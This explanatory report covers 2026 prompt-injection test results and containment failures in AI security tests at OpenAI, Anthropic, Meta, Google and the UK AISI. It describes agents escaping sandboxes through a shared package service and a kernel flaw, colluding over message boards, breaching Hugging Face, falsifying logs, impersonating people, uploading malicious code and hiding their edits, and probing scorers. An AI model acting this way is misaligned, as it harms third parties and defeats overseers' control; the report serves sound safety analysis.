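Auto mode, which combines probes with an action classifier, had the clearest result. Anthropic tested it in Claude Cowork on 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts each. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 81 scenarios without safeguards and in one with auto mode. For Opus 5, the number fell from 11 to zero. This is much better evidence for auto mode than Trajectory Labs' result of zero, because many of the attacks on Opus 4.8 worked when auto mode was off. Still, zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios at 95% confidence.

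Opus 5 is no longer Anthropic's newest model. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later system card, reports that resistance to indirect prompt injection has improved further.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The browser attacks probably made auto mode look more effective than it is. Professional testers had developed them against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on other models. An attacker who knew that a classifier would review the agent's actions would look for a harmful action that the classifier tends to approve.

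The attacks in HarnessSecurity-Bench were also fixed before the trials. Turning on network isolation blocked attacks that needed the network, but a real attacker who noticed the isolation might try to damage local files instead. The on-off comparison therefore measures how well a protection stops attacks that were not designed to get around it. The benchmark also includes no attacks on the sandbox itself, unlike the container benchmark described earlier.

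Live competitions come closer to real attacks. For its May system card, Anthropic had Gray Swan run a one-week contest in which experts attacked several models directly, without knowing which model they were attacking. Opus 4.8 again ranked between Opus 4.7 and the older Sonnet 4.6. But the Claude models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, so the contest tested only the models, not the complete systems.

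### Other models

Zhu and colleagues used one model, which made their comparison cleaner, but a different model could change both the starting rates and the effect of a protection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian et al., 2026), which reports on another public competition, found attack success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each of the 13 models was vulnerable to some attacks. The organisers published 95 attacks that worked against a Qwen model but not against any closed-source model.

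In a test that uses planted instructions, a sandbox can add little protection to a model that already ignores nearly all of them. The sandbox might still matter a great deal when the model makes its own mistakes, which such a test doesn't measure. A more capable model might also be better at finding another way to run a blocked program.

Published scores are hard to compare across companies. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged*, Anthropic's May 2026 system card showed how attack success rose with repeated attempts, but the latest documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta did not report this.

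### Long tasks and real users

The trials in HarnessSecurity-Bench lasted 14 minutes on average and involved about 32 tool calls. That is long enough for an agent to read a planted instruction and act on it, but probably too short to show what happens when a summary omits a restriction, an approval remains in effect for hours, or the agent rereads a planted instruction in its own notes the next day.

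No real users took part either, so the 29.2% attack success rate with approvals on depends on how one model answered the requests. People in Anthropic's tester study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so a tired developer might do considerably worse than that model, though a careful one who knows the project might do better.

Zhu and colleagues also used only benign user instructions, so their results don't cover the attack route in Anthropic's February exercise, where an employee pasted in a harmful prompt.

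## What did the containment failures of 2026 show?

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) all disclosed that models in their security tests had acted against real companies or people. These tests ask a model to attack a practice target, so that developers can learn how much damage it could do if someone misused it. People's mistakes in setting up a test, flaws in the software around it, and the model's own conduct can each contribute to such an incident. In the three best-documented cases they combined differently:

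| Tests | Set-up | Software flaws | Model conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supposedly isolated agents shared a package service that could reach the internet | Previously unknown flaws in that service let agents out | Agents broke into other companies' systems to help them cheat |
| Anthropic, four cases | A mistake left the tests connected to the internet | The models needed none to get out | Models discounted evidence that their targets were real |
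| AISI | Testers allowed internet access on purpose | The models needed none to get out | Agents targeted real people and a real software project |

### The boundary at OpenAI

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. Each agent had its own container with no direct connection to the internet. Agents could install software through Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI hosted itself. Artifactory could connect to the internet, so the isolation of every container depended on it.

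Many of the containers used the same credential for Artifactory, and the service did not separate one user's activity from another's. Agents that were supposed to work alone found they could leave messages there for each other. After OpenAI withdrew the shared credential, the agents could still do this with only the access needed to install packages.

On July 9, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network rules blocked the connection. The agent instead got out through flaws in Artifactory, as others had done the day before. The network rules had worked as written, but they allowed connections to a service that agents could exploit to get out. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) reports that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws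 in Artifactory.

### What the agents reached

Hugging Face was the worst affected. Between July 10 and 13, agents used credentials that its customers had accidentally made public and exploited flaws in the company's own systems. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, copied four private code repositories and obtained production credentials. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

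Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew whose agents were responsible. The company found no sign that anyone had tampered with public models or datasets, and it verified that its published software was clean. It closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The agents had spread over a weekend, and the company also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

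When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked them because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff had to run an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own computers instead. OpenAI's agents had been running without equivalent safeguards because the company wanted to measure their full abilities.

The agents also took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to anyone on the internet. Modal's technology chief said that its isolation between customers held (quoted in Willison, 2026). At another company, which OpenAI does not name, agents used a customer's account to store stolen material.

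On July 19, agents also used a flaw in the Linux kernel to get from Artifactory's container to its host machine, and then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data. Green notes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that the flaw had been public for weeks, and that OpenAI had rebuilt Artifactory earlier that month without patching it.

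### The missed warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent was using the message board, and agents were reaching the internet without permission | They did not intervene, according to Green |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network scanning, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
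| July 5 | Artifactory had crashed, and someone had gained administrator access to it | They took it offline, rebuilt it and removed the shared credential |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory | They stopped ExploitGym, and connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

In the July 5 response, staff blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator access and reported it to JFrog. But the new copy of Artifactory still connected the containers to the internet, and agents found another way through it less than two days after it went online. The message board also reappeared. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the communication between agents was.

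Detection worked on June 27. The tool raised an alert, and staff correctly identified its source, including the use of Artifactory to reach other systems. They then let the run continue, a decision that more sensors would not have changed.

OpenAI also missed a later clue. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

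The agents were also active outside OpenAI's systems in May. Moody (2026) describes how they took over an old German-language wiki, used it as another message board, and impersonated its administrator. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In OpenAI's internal tests, no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

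(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work for longer. The research model behind most of the attack had been through training that favoured persistence and, as described earlier, sometimes rewarded probing. When a task was impossible, such a model had a lot of time and no legitimate way to succeed.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6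 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the required answers. But they assumed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating. No such check existed, so they could have submitted those answers and passed.

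If METR is right, keeping the solutions off the internet would not have prevented the attack. A stricter scorer might not have prevented it either, because the agents were already trying to get around one they had imagined. Giving them solvable tasks, or credit for reporting that a task was impossible, would have addressed the motive more directly.

Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined in partly to help other agents. Some also gave up their chance of passing to run experiments for the group, which let the group learn things that no agent could have learned alone. A safety test of a single agent would not have shown this cooperation.

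METR also found that agents had falsified parts of their tool-use records in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small and obvious experiments. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors received. The two organisations may have been describing different runs or logs. In either case, an operator should not rely only on records that an agent's own machine produces.

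OpenAI chose the period that the investigation covered and could remove confidential details from the report, although METR says that the published version leaves out nothing important to its conclusions. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the descriptions of the agents' motives.

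### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI first removed Artifactory from the affected research environment and, on July 25, stopped all training and use of the research model. It then announced more lasting changes:

- High-risk code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines.
- Two independent layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster, limit where that code can connect.
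- OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces the services that sandboxes can still reach.
- Monitors examine models' written reasoning and actions during training and testing, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour.
- New tools will let staff shut down a whole class of evaluations quickly.

The two network layers help if an agent breaks one of them, but not much if both permit the same vulnerable service, so restricting the services matters at least as much as adding a layer.

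OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert about it is false. Of the changes, this one best addresses the failure on June 27, because the staff who traced the scanning to ExploitGym would have had to stop the run.

OpenAI also argues that its commercial products were better protected than these tests. In preliminary experiments, it ran Codex's auto-review on records of the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. In another experiment, using the Codex harness and its standard instructions cut the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure by more than 99%. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

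These claims are plausible, but OpenAI tested them after it knew what to look for. METR did not check them, because how well the safeguards worked was outside its remit. A hundredfold reduction might also cut harm by less than a hundredfold. It would leave about 12 of the 1,200 agents on the board, and it took only one agent to find the Hugging Face credentials and share them with the others.

The repairs had not closed every route out of the network by September. Green reports that OpenAI caught an agent that month using DNS lookups to contact an outside chatbot, and this time it paused training of its latest internal model.

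### The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic disclosed four cases between July 30 and September 9. All four began with the misconfiguration described earlier. The models had been told that the tests were offline, but the misconfiguration left them connected to the internet, so no model had to break out of a sandbox. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where strangers could have installed it.

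The models' conduct is harder to judge because they had been falsely told they were in a simulation, which gave them some reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned. Correcting the network setting would have prevented all four cases, but it would not have changed how the models treated evidence that their targets were real.

Some of the real websites in Anthropic's October report, described earlier, belonged to US government agencies. *Fortune* reported that in July Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police said the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it was unacceptable. Blocking every unknown address would not have helped if the test required the model to use live websites. Anthropic suspended live internet access for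 all its internal evaluations.

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to reports by CNN in August and *The Indian Express* in September. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies. The tests must have had some route to the internet, and the models used it against companies that had not agreed to take part. Those facts alone don't show whether the route was deliberate, a configuration error or a software flaw, so it is harder to tell from these cases which protection to repair.

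### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

AISI's agents targeted real people without escaping their sandbox. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models in July. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the limits of the test.

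Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions occurred in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs and 1 of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. These rates are poor estimates of how often each model misbehaves, because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

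In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic had found no attempt at concealment in its own four cases, but this case shows that the same model could conceal its actions in a different test.

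AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on July 28, and staff shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert. That was much faster than OpenAI's response, but the behaviour had started three days earlier, and no monitor was checking the agents' actions as they happened.

Configuration contributed here too. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the task could not be solved within the rules. But agents also went beyond the test in runs where they had everything they needed. They had no instruction to leave real people alone, because AISI had thought models with safety training didn't need one. AISI cannot yet say how far the agents understood that the people they contacted were real.

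AISI is adding detailed network controls and live monitoring, and will now require a reason to give a test access to the internet. It already used such controls in its other evaluations.

### Can sandboxing be enough for more capable models?

The case for sandboxing is that developers know how to build adequate sandboxes but have failed to do so consistently. Most of the mistakes were ordinary. OpenAI gave thousands of isolated agents a shared service and left a known kernel flaw unpatched. Anthropic's tests had a connection left open by mistake, and AISI opened one on purpose. Strong boundaries often held. OpenAI's network rules blocked the direct route, no agent broke out of AISI's virtual machines, and Modal's platform kept its other customers safe.

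Whiteley (2026) argues in *The AI escape is a red herring* that the real problem is that people can't tell a good sandbox from a bad one. OpenAI's case fits this argument because the company had considered its environment secure. If Whiteley is right, better sandbox tests could prevent many future incidents even as models improve.

The opposing case is that a more capable model can find flaws that nobody knew to fix. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an experiment by the security company Trail of Bits with GPT-5.6-Cyber. The model succeeded often enough to convince the experimenter that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain such an agent. Even a harmless feature such as a display gives the agent more code to attack. OpenAI's repairs rely on virtual machines and may share this weakness, although a stripped-down microVM has far fewer places to attack than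 a standard virtual machine.

Correct configuration also gives less assurance when the flaws are unknown. OpenAI could have patched the kernel, but not the flaws in Artifactory that its agents were the first to find. A defender has to protect every service an agent can reach, while thousands of agents can search for weaknesses in parallel and share what they learn.

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, observes in an essay quoted by Willison (2026) that agents in separate sandboxes changed each other's behaviour through a shared package cache. Personal assistants could do the same through email or shared documents. A planted instruction could then spread like a computer worm, with each hijacked agent passing it to the next. Stronger sandboxes would not solve this problem, because no agent would have to escape.

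An operator could block the agents in OpenAI's tests from communicating with each other, because they had no legitimate reason to do so. But an email assistant is of little use if it can't exchange messages with strangers. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, gives a related example of an agent that could call only a permitted booking service but could act on anyone's reservations.

Both sides are partly right, because they have different agents in mind. For an agent that needs no outside connection, such as one that repairs code with its packages already installed, a small virtual machine with no network access could still be enough. It would have prevented nearly everything described above. The Trail of Bits result is the best reason to doubt that such a machine will remain enough, and regularly testing the sandbox by having the newest models attack it would show when it no longer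 is.

Sandboxing alone can't be enough for an agent that has to use the internet or write to people, however capable it is. AISI's incident shows this most clearly, since the agents did all their damage through access they were meant to have. The operator of such an agent also needs limits on individual actions, live monitoring and a model that stops when it runs out of legitimate options. Anthropic warns that the possible damage grows with an agent's access, so a model's good record is a weak reason to remove its limits.

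### The regulators' enquiries

Regulators have also responded to the incidents. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December.

Since August 2, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers internal tests like these. That argument seems stronger for OpenAI's research model, which was never meant for release, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. If the argument succeeds, the Act would not apply to the tests in which developers switch off the most safeguards.

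The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Because it is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, it would probably have to show that a containment failure harmed consumers or that a company misled them about its safeguards.
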